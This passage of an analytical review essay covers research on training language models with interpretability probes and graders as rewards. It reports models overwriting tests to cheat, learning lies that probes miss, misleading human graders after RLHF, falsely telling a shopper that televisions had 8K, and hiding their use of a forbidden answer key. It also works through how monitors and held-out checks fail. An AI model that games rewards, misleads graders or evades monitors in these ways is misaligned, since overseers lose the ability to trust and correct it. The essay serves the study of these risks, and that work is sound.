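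Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, claims that learning to handle false claims was easier for the model than finding text that fooled the probes, and the results support this. The paper also draws a broader conclusion, that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing representations. The experiment can't show this because a frozen copy of the model read the text, so changes in the trained model's representations earned no reward.

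Training also made the model more likely to give up true claims, a side effect that gets little attention in either account. The classification probe sometimes flags a true claim. When they had to reconsider such claims, the untrained model maintained 38% of them and the trained model almost none. In an average answer, the trained model withdrew or rewrote about 0.9 true claims while repairing about 3.1 false ones. The 58% figure is already net of this damage, but a reader who sees a correct statement retracted would still be misled.

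The model learned to give way whenever anyone challenged it, because doing so raised its reward on average. The published rules never reward the model for standing by a claim, and the reward probes were trained only on responses to claims that Gemini had found false, so their training data had no examples of the model wrongly withdrawing a true claim.

Another problem with the evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and judged the outcome. If Gemini makes a systematic mistake, the probes learn it, the model learns to exploit it and the final evaluation counts the result as a success. For example, Gemini may too readily accept retractions that only vaguely identify the right error. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a rail merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, when it actually did so in 2019. In its retraction, the model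 wrote that it was not aware of any blocked acquisition in 2005 and advised the user to check the source. Gemini passed the retraction, but a reader might conclude from it that the merger was never blocked.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the grader makes their labels consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, though they report no error rate. A second grader not used for the labelling would be a better test.

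### When the reward pulls the other way

Nothing in the hallucination experiment rewarded Gemma for keeping a false claim. A probe is tested more severely when the behaviour it is meant to detect is also rewarded.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a study led by Wong, used the same test-overwriting task and kind of probe penalty as the later experiments by Wong and colleagues. Without intervention, the trained Qwen3-4B cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems.

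None of the three runs with the probe penalty learned to cheat. Each produced at most three cheating answers out of roughly 51,000. This is odd, because the probe was right only 80% of the time during training, while one run in three learned to cheat with an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time.

*Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have picked up on precursors of cheating. A simpler possibility is that accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. It counts false alarms and missed cheats equally, but only missed cheats pay. Answers earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. If the monitor catches a share t of cheats and subtracts a penalty P for each, the average cheat earns

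3.5 − tP

An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5. On a problem the model can't solve, cheating therefore earns more on average unless the penalty P is at least 3/t, where t is the fraction of cheats the monitor catches. The study set P to 3, so the monitor had to catch every cheat to remove the incentive. The failed run went wrong because, at t = 0.9, cheating still earned 0.8 on average. A penalty of 4 would have lowered that average to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest code more severely whenever the monitor flagged it by mistake. A probe that is right only 80% of the time could still have t close to 1 if nearly all its errors were false alarms.

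Removing flagged answers from training worked less well than penalizing them. In one of three runs that removed them, the model learned to cheat after the probe began flagging more than half of all answers. So few answers remained that the cheats the probe had missed dominated training. Even with a perfect monitor, cheating rose to 0.9%, because the model still earned rewards for correct answers that also tampered with the tests, which reinforced the tampering.

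Three clean runs turned out to be weak evidence that the penalty works, since models learned to cheat despite a probe penalty in Wong's later experiments with Engels and Nanda.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, shows how badly a probe can fail as a reward. A model with half a billion parameters had to combine given numbers into an equation with a given result. A linear probe scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 98% of the time, and using it to choose among 16 finished answers raised accuracy by 12 points. When the probe's score was the only reward in training, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

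In a second run, which started from a less trained model, every answer came to use phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "Let me analyze this step by step", but the answers often then broke the rules of the puzzle. These phrases had correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data (0.32), so the probe had learned to respond to them. By the end of the run, the correlation had fallen to 0.03. This is an example of causal Goodhart, and it happened with a simpler probe than any of Goodfire's, so using a simple probe is not enough to prevent it.

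Yeung and Ramaswamy's set-up had another weakness compared with Goodfire's. They call the model that the probe read "frozen", but they reloaded it from the latest version of the trained model in every round, so its activations could drift as training went on. The change in wording probably accounts for much of the failure, but the small model and narrow task make it hard to say which difference mattered most.

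The failure disappeared when they multiplied the probe's score by the result of a program that checks the equation. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Goodfire also multiplies its probe's score, but by scores for readability and specificity. Multiplying by a second score protects only against the faults that score detects, and Goodfire would have had little need for the probe if there had been an easy way to check the facts exactly.

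### The most forbidden technique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a prohibition, calling training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* states the argument as a general law that optimization pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

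Yudkowsky's claim fits the evidence well, partly because it allows for both real improvement and evasion. The models that learned to tell lies the lie detector missed show evasion, as does the arithmetic model that learned to sound careful. Gemma shows mostly real improvement, at least over 360 steps. The claim doesn't predict how large each effect will be, which a developer would need to know.

The general law is harder to test because the word "eventually" makes it compatible with any finite experiment in which the probe survived. It predicted the result of Goodfire's experiment poorly, since the monitoring probes' catch rate fell by only about one percentage point. But the experiment was a lenient test because the reward came from probes on a frozen copy of the model, so training could damage the trained model's activations only as a side effect.

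It is also debatable whether the prohibition covers Goodfire's method. One participant in the discussion below *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that a typical reward model is basically a probe, since it uses a linear formula to read a score off a language model's last layer. Developers have used such models for years. Goodfire's reward probes read middle layers of a fixed network, so they are reward models that take little compute and have most of their weights frozen. Like other reward models, they can score text higher than it deserves. By the same reasoning, their success is little evidence that it would be safe to train on the live activations of the model being trained.

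Another reply in *goodfire and training on interpretability* uses an example from human psychology. People feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain seems to reward or punish particular internal states. Yet compassion doesn't wear off with age. According to the reply, this suggests that there is some safe way to connect internal states to rewards, although many ways are harmful. The example is at best an existence proof, since nobody knows how the brain keeps that reward from being gamed.

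### Goodfire's case and Nanda's reply

In Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, chief scientist Tom McGrath argues for using interpretability throughout training. He compares current practice to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, because developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and try again without seeing what the model learns from each example.

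The essay illustrates this with a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath breaks the weight update down into readable features, finds one group for maths and another for pirate talk, and proposes keeping only the first. But deleting the pirate directions from the update does not work, because the training data still reward pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid the problem, but the essay doesn't describe them.

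One critic in the forum discussion answers that selective updates would help only if someone could correctly interpret every component, since otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts that nobody understands. The hallucination experiment can't settle this because it used ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward and filtered no gradients, so McGrath's larger programme still needs its own evidence.

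Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to the critics in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda argues that researchers should find out what happens when developers train frontier models using their internals, but does not claim that developers should do so. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but not on internals.

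Nanda also predicts when training on probes will work. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a better score, so if the model can do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. The probe has to be very robust when defeating it is the only way to do well on the task.

This fits the experiments better than either a ban or a general endorsement. Gemma had an easy honest option, because admitting uncertainty earned a decent reward and required no extra knowledge. Qwen3-4B could solve only about a fifth of its training problems before training, so cheating was the easier way to earn the full reward. The arithmetic model could imitate careful reasoning more easily than it could improve its arithmetic. In the lie-detector experiments, telling the truth was easy, but an undetected lie earned twice as much. These cases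 differ in many other ways, and the pattern is easier to see in hindsight than it would have been to predict. Still, it suggests checking, before training on a probe, how much reward a model would get for behaving well and how hard that would be.

Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps than about training against one fixed probe, because retraining pressures the model to become unreadable to probes in general. After training against a fixed probe, a new probe may still work. Another participant in the discussion suspects that training through the reward is worse than training through the loss for a similar reason. Trial and error may find changes that defeat many probes, while gradients through a probe may teach the model to defeat that particular one. Nanda replies that nobody knows and that someone should run the experiment.

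### Keeping a check out of training

Much of the opposition rests on a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's, that developers should always keep at least one trustworthy check out of training. A commenter on Nanda's essay explains why this rule matters especially for a model's internals. If a developer trains on the model's behaviour, its written reasoning can still reveal a problem, and if that becomes unreliable too, the developer can still inspect the activations. Once the developer has trained on the activations, no deeper level is left to inspect.

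A short calculation shows what a held-out check is worth. Let h be the probability that training produced an honest model, and f the probability that a dishonest one passes the held-out check. If honest models always pass, then the probability that a model which passes is honest is

h / (h + (1 − h)f)

With h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a pass raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 91%. With f = 0.9, a pass raises it only to 53%. Training doesn't use the held-out check, but it can still increase f if that check depends on the same features as the one used in training. Wong and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen, since the held-out judges lost much of their accuracy along with the training judge.

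A held-out check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer might train a dishonest model, see it fail the check, change the set-up and try again. If every attempt produces a dishonest model and f, the chance that such a model passes, is 0.1, then the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 88%. One critic of Goodfire values the ordinary cycle of training and evaluation because it does not optimize internals to look good. But a developer who repeats that cycle until an interpretability check passes is also optimizing internals to look good, though more slowly.

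Goodfire's experiment had no fully held-out check. The monitoring probes came closest, but they were used to select which claims the model had to reconsider, read some of the same layers as the reward probes, and were trained using the same grader. A pass on such a check therefore has a fairly high f.

McGrath accepts the need for separation and proposes using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training tools run on every example, so they need to use little compute. Testing happens rarely, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath concedes that the tools' independence is limited if they all rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent things. Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe also breaks activation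 oracles.

Nanda questions how much a developer protects by refusing to train on a model's internals, since no existing lie detector is reliable enough to trust. This weakens the case for banning such training in research on small models, whose activations nobody relies on. But it is a poor reason to train a frontier model on its internals, because a better detector developed later would be useless if the model had already learned to evade it.

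### What developers do now

In February 2026, Nanda said that developers generally trained freely on behaviour, avoided training on written reasoning and did not train on internals, mainly because internals are a nuisance to use. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, which describe how a company tested a model before release. Nanda considered those uses experimental and did not think any safety conclusion depended on them.

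The difficulty of adding probes to training may not deter developers for long. Nanda thought that changing a frontier company's training system to include them would be hard enough that developers would do it only for a large benefit. When someone asked why a developer couldn't simply feed the probe's output into the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only fairly annoying to build, rather than very annoying. A participant replied with an estimate that the changes would take a few days at most, since a probe needs little memory or computation.

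Some critics worry about Goodfire's commercial incentives. The company had just raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, and participants in *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, asked how it could earn that back without selling training methods to frontier companies. McGrath replied that such companies would make terrible customers because there are few of them and they could easily build the methods themselves. But McGrath declined to rule them out as customers and said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools.

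The two sides are closer on frontier training than the slogan suggests. McGrath wrote in the same thread that he would endorse using these techniques in a frontier run only with a strong way to keep training separate from testing. One of Goodfire's sharper critics there came to support research on how large the effects are, but doubted that a company with a product to sell should do it. The two sides still disagree about who has the burden of proof. A commenter on Nanda's essay expects developers to adopt any useful method until someone shows that it hides bad behaviour, but thinks they should first have to show that it doesn't.

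## Explanations graded by people

A person who grades a model's explanation usually has only the text and whatever they have time to look up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on these grades, usually through a reward model. This could teach a model to convince people rather than to be right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known evidence that this happens. A later reanalysis found faults in the training set-up that change what the result means.

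### More wrong answers accepted

Wen and colleagues used a reading task from the QuALITY dataset and a programming task from the APPS dataset. In the reading task, a model receives a long story and a question with two possible answers, then picks an answer and argues for it. In the programming task, the model writes a program to solve a stated problem.

No one graded the model's outputs during training. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on questions with known answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem. People later judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five native English speakers had three minutes for each argument and could consult the story. Ten people with Python experience, mainly students, had up to ten minutes for each program and could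 run their own tests.

Training did not make the models better at either task, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. The graders' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. Most graders made more errors after the models were trained, including more than 70% of those on the reading task and 90% on the programming task. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540 before training.

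In one story, the Belphins who govern the Earth are robots. The trained model generated an argument that they were an alien race, backed by selected quotations, and the grader found it convincing. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and contained a mistake that was easy to find.

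Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. These models became more accurate and misled graders far less often, but on the reading task their arguments were so unconvincing that graders often chose "unsure".

A probe for deception worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. This may be because the RLHF-trained model did not internally represent its programs as wrong, which would leave the probe with no deception to detect.

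### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work. When they reran the reading experiment, each trained model gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before training, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They traced this to the training code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer its question, and about 86–88% did not. GPT-4o seems a reasonable judge, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

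The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they could only score how the argument sounded.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that graders found hard to read.

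Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. To do this, they had to replace Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50%, the same as guessing. The reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared.

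Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but one of their own runs suggests another cause. In that run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. The reward hacking disappeared even though accuracy stayed near chance. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, and they did not test which. Restoring the story explains the large gain in accuracy. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it excludes a model that keeps guessing while its arguments become more persuasive.

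Chandna and colleagues reanalyzed only the reading task with the general reward model. They did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model or run the programming training. Each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They argue that the human result should weaken too, because a model has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to mislead people. That is plausible but untested. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only human graders could show whether it had.

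### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate poor supervision. They neither prompted the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, a reward model without the story represents a person who has no time to check a long article. They pointed out that earlier experiments on debate had also withheld the text from the judges, that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

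Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier work had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the missing text. The reply is also a weaker defense of the text missing from the model's reading than from the grader's, because a busy grader is a realistic problem but no reason to train a model on questions that it can't answer either.

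Both sides agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment measures how strongly this incentive affects models in ordinary RLHF, and the faults they found justify that doubt. The 24.1% figure does measure how people judged these particular models, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the model and the grader could both read the story.

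### What a grader without the evidence can reward

A small example shows why the missing story matters. Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. It can read the story carefully, which gives the right answer 80% of the time but leads to a plain argument. Or it can guess, which gives the right answer 50% of the time, and invent quotations that make its argument look well supported.

A grader without the story approves 80% of the arguments with quotations and 40% of the plain ones, whether or not the answer is right. A grader with the story ignores the style and approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

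| Approval rate | Grader without the story | Grader with the story |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reading, plain argument | 40% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Guess, invented quotations | 80% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% |

Training with the uninformed grader pushes the model towards inventing quotations. Its approval rate doubles while its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, and the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 40% to 80%. Training with the informed grader favours careful reading.

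If the model can see only the opening of the story, careful reading may be no more accurate than guessing. Both methods then earn 50% from the informed grader, so the model has no incentive to read carefully even when the grader sees all the evidence. The uninformed grader still rewards invented quotations more. The original reading experiment was similar, since most questions were unanswerable and the reward model could not see the story.

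Occasional checking may not be enough. If the grader checks a share c of the answers against the story, careful reading earns 0.74c + 0.4(1 − c) and guessing earns 0.5c + 0.8(1 − c). The two are equal at c = 0.625, so careful reading earns more only if the grader checks more than five answers in eight. An extra penalty for invented quotations would lower this threshold.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person sees only an observation o, such as a log, and not the full course of events s. The person values the observation at

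V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where G(s) is the true value of what happened and B(s | o) is how likely the person thinks it is, given what they saw. RLHF then favours whatever makes V(o) high. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. If the user believes that a log without errors means success 70% of the time, hiding the error raises the apparent value of a failure from 0 to 7.

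Lang and colleagues show that if RLHF settles on a behaviour worse than the best available one, that behaviour makes results look better than they are, sacrifices real value to make a good impression (for instance by filling the log with needless detail), or does both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a person whose choices follow their beliefs apart from random noise, conditions more favourable to RLHF than real grading. It also assumes that the person does not know how the model tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew that the model hid its errors would discount a clean log and give correct feedback on average.

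The original reading experiment couldn't separate the effects of the grader's ignorance from those of the model's. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that always had the facts, in a table of product features that the customer could not see. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the assistant. When it gave its rating straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the trained assistant said that two did.

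When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the assistant admitted that no television met the requirement. This is better evidence for the mechanism because only the timing of the rating changed, and the assistant could have told the truth from the start. The main weakness is that a language model gave all the training ratings. However, people who tried the finished assistants also did better with the one trained on these later ratings.

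A shopper eventually finds out what is in the box. Someone who grades a description of a model's activations has no such moment.

### How persuasive models are now

The models in the experiments above had at most 8 billion parameters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

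The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups tested, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the other side had made things up.

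The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This decline would offer little protection in training, where a grader gives a verdict within minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well models can persuade people when instructed to. They did not train a model on people's approval of its explanations, and most of their topics were political questions without a correct answer. The results suggest that a strong model could easily win over graders if training rewarded it for trying, but they don't show how often ordinary training has that effect.

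### People judging explanations that are wrong

Factual questions allow a stricter test because researchers can count how often people accept a false answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong.

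So people can learn to discount a bad adviser, but only if they see the correct answers. The ideal reasoner in Lang and colleagues' proof already knows how the model behaves, but a grader who never sees correct answers has little chance to learn this. Even with feedback, participants who had come to see the adviser as unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

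An earlier experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), had 1,192 people rate news headlines before and after reading an explanation by GPT-3. The deceptive explanations, which argued that true headlines were false or that false ones were true, changed beliefs more than the honest ones did.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to university entrance problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

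| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it carried some information. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, which is encouraging for debate, where models argue opposite sides before a judge. But each condition had only 25 participants and about 100 judgments of wrong answers,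 so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the written reasoning. The model that gave the answers had produced the written reasoning before answering, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards. Written reasoning is not always faithful, however, and it can be long and hard to follow.

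## Explanations scored by a reward model

A reward model usually replaces human graders. It receives the prompt and the response, including any reasoning that the model being trained writes before its answer (often called a chain of thought, or CoT). It can score whether that reasoning sounds acceptable, but it cannot detect whether the reasoning produced the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) introduces two tasks in which this limitation matters.

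### A forbidden answer key

In one task, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B receives a multiple-choice maths problem and a "math book" that contains the solution, with instructions not to use it. In the other, the model fills a blank with a male or female pronoun, in sentences such as one about a client who phones a toolmaker after hearing good reviews. Its instructions are not to rely on stereotypes about the profession.

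To find out what a reward model would encourage, Ferreira and colleagues had a larger Llama model write three responses to each of 200 maths problems. One was wrong, one was correct and admitted using the key, and one was correct and did not mention it. An off-the-shelf reward model with 27 billion parameters scored both correct responses above the wrong one, but it gave a lower score to the one that admitted using the key. When the prompt did not forbid the key, admitting its use did not lower the score. A model trained on these scores would score highest by using the key without mentioning it.

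The researchers used a counterfactual test to check whether the model used the key, because the text alone does not show this. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and asked again. If the answer changes, the cue probably influenced it, though a single change can be chance because sampled answers vary anyway. The difference across the whole test set measures how much the model relies on the cue.

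They then sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. This optimizes for the reward model's score without changing the weights of the model being sampled. A language model counted how many responses disclosed using the cue.

| Percentage of responses | Maths: correct | Maths: admits using key | Pronouns: stereotyped | Pronouns: admits stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
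| One response, cue removed | 56.4 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 9.8 |
| One response, cue present | 75.2 | 2.7 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Best of 16, cue removed | 78.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 8.1 |
| Best of 16, cue present | 93.6 | 1.7 | 72.4 | 30.3 |

On the maths task, selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues read this as the reward model promoting deceptive responses. But selection also raised accuracy by 22 points when there was no key to use, so most of the improvement may come from the reward model recognising good solutions. The key raised accuracy by 18.8 points before selection and 15.0 points after it, but the share of errors it removed grew from 43% to 70%.

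The fall in admissions is also small, from about seven responses to about four on 254 test questions. The stronger result is that even before any selection, the model admitted using the key in fewer than 3% of responses, although the key raised its accuracy by almost 19 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also measure the share of responses that are correct only when the key is present and don't acknowledge using it. This share rises steadily as they choose from more samples, but part of the rise comes from the method of comparison. They compare the best of 16 responses given with the key to one random response given without it. If neither side had the key, the best of 16 would be correct 78.6% of the time and the random response 56.4%, so at least 22% of questions would still seem to depend on the key.

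Their training experiment avoids this mismatch, so its results are more trustworthy than the best-of-16 figures. For each question, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses and trained the model on the pairs with DPO, which needs no new samples during training. They then took the majority answer of 16 samples both with and without the key. Unacknowledged reliance rose from 27.2% of questions to about 34% with either of two reward models, a smaller effect than the best-of-16 figures suggest.

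### Stereotypes stated openly

The pronoun results are almost the reverse. The model clearly relied more on the cue after selection, since the profession's effect on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, but it is much less clear that the model concealed this. Stereotyped answers rose by 15.7 points and admissions by 7, but the ratio of admissions to stereotyped answers barely changed, from about 41% before selection to 42% after. With the best of 16, the profession added 22.2 points of admissions, slightly more than the 20.9 points it added to stereotyped answers. The admissions and the stereotyped answers may not be in the same responses, but there is no sign of growing concealment in the totals.

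Some of the admissions are probably not real. The researchers checked 100 responses to each task by hand, and the labels from the language model that counts admissions matched theirs on 95 maths responses but only 79 pronoun responses. Most of the model's errors on pronouns were false positives. In one, the response used "his" as the conventional default in English, and the model counted this as a stereotype about lodging managers.

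The result also varies with the models used. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, stereotyped answers rose from 55.8% to 68.1% and admissions fell from 27.6% to 26.5%, which looks more like concealment. After DPO training of the 8-billion-parameter model, unacknowledged reliance on the profession rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8% with a smaller one. The larger reward model apparently did not penalize stereotyped reasoning that the prompt had forbidden, so training gave the 8-billion-parameter model little incentive to hide it.

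### Telling the reward model about the cue

The fix uses the counterfactual test during selection and training. When the test suggests that the cue affected an answer, the researchers append a sentence to the response, written as if from the model, that admits this, for example by saying it used the solutions. The reward model then scores the response with the added sentence.

In the simpler version, any change of answer triggers the confession. The stricter version also requires that the cue points to the original answer and not to the new one. The stricter version works better, probably because wrong answers to maths problems vary from sample to sample. The simpler version adds confessions to many of these wrong answers too, so the confessions no longer separate answers that used the key from the rest.

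With the stricter version, best-of-16 accuracy on the maths task fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, closing 41% of the gap to the model without the key. Stereotyped answers fell from 72.4% to 57.5%, closing 71% of the gap. The simpler version closed 9% of the gap on the maths task and 32% on stereotyped answers. Adding a confession to every response had little effect, so the information in the test mattered, not just the extra sentence. In DPO training, both versions cut the profession's effect by about 7 or 8 points on average. On the maths task, the stricter version cut the key's effect by only 2.4 points, and the simpler one hardly changed it.

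Admissions barely changed, at 1.8% for maths and 29.0% for pronouns with the stricter version, because admitting use of the key scored no higher than hiding it. Suppose a correct response scores 10 if it doesn't mention the key and 6 if it admits using it, while a wrong response scores 2. A model that can't solve the problem scores 10 by using the key without saying so. With the appended confession, it scores 6 whether or not its own reasoning mentions the key, which is still more than it would get for a wrong answer. The reward model would discourage use of the key only if it scored an admitted violation below an honest failure.

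Chance also weakens the repair. The researchers compare each of the 16 responses with a separately drawn response from the version without the cue. Suppose ten of the 16 are correct thanks to the key, and the model solves the problem a quarter of the time without it. Each correct response then has a one in four chance of escaping the confession, and the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

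The reward model will tend to pick that one. This is regressional Goodhart, because selecting the best score also selects for luck in the test. Comparing each response with all 16 existing responses from the version without the key would remove most of the luck.

A trained model could defeat the test more systematically by giving the same biased answer when the cue is missing. The pronoun results may be a sign of this. After DPO training with the larger reward model, the simpler repair reduced the profession's effect from 20.9 points to 7.5. Stereotyped answers fell by 6.1 points when the profession was present but rose by 7.3 points when "person" replaced it. The model may have learned to use other hints in the sentence, or the repair may have undone an unrelated effect of the ordinary training. In either case, more than half of the apparent improvement came from the increase in stereotyped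 answers when the profession was absent.

The test's advantage over a grader who reads explanations is that no choice of words can change its result. But it requires a cue that someone has already identified, a version of the prompt without that cue, and a suitable confession. The stricter version also requires knowing which answer the cue favours. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find and remove sensitive cues automatically, but they did not test this, and a cue that nobody thinks to look for would still go unnoticed.

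### Rewarding the admission itself

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead reward the reasoning for being informative. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favours the rewritten version over the original.

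Like a reward model, the simulator is a language model reading text, but the trainers compare the simulator's prediction with the model's actual answer. Persuasive reasoning gets no reward if it leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. The method doesn't penalize the model for using the cue, so it also avoids the conflict that made it advantageous to stay silent about the cue in the maths task.

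Hase and Potts measure success with the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly recognizes as uninfluenced. Reasoning that attributed every answer to a cue would score 0, because the simulator would recognize no answers as uninfluenced. Training raised the score by 35 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

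The gain depends heavily on which questions the simulator is tested on. Its accuracy rose by only 2 points when it had to predict answers to varied related questions rather than the same question without a cue. The gain also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to explain its answers in general.

In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) use a separate method to trace which words influenced a model's answer, then direct the model's attention to those words as it writes the explanation. They report that explanations became more faithful in counterfactual tests. The model's weights don't change, so there is no optimization pressure on the explanation, but the explanation's quality depends on the tracing method.

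### Reasoning graded by accident

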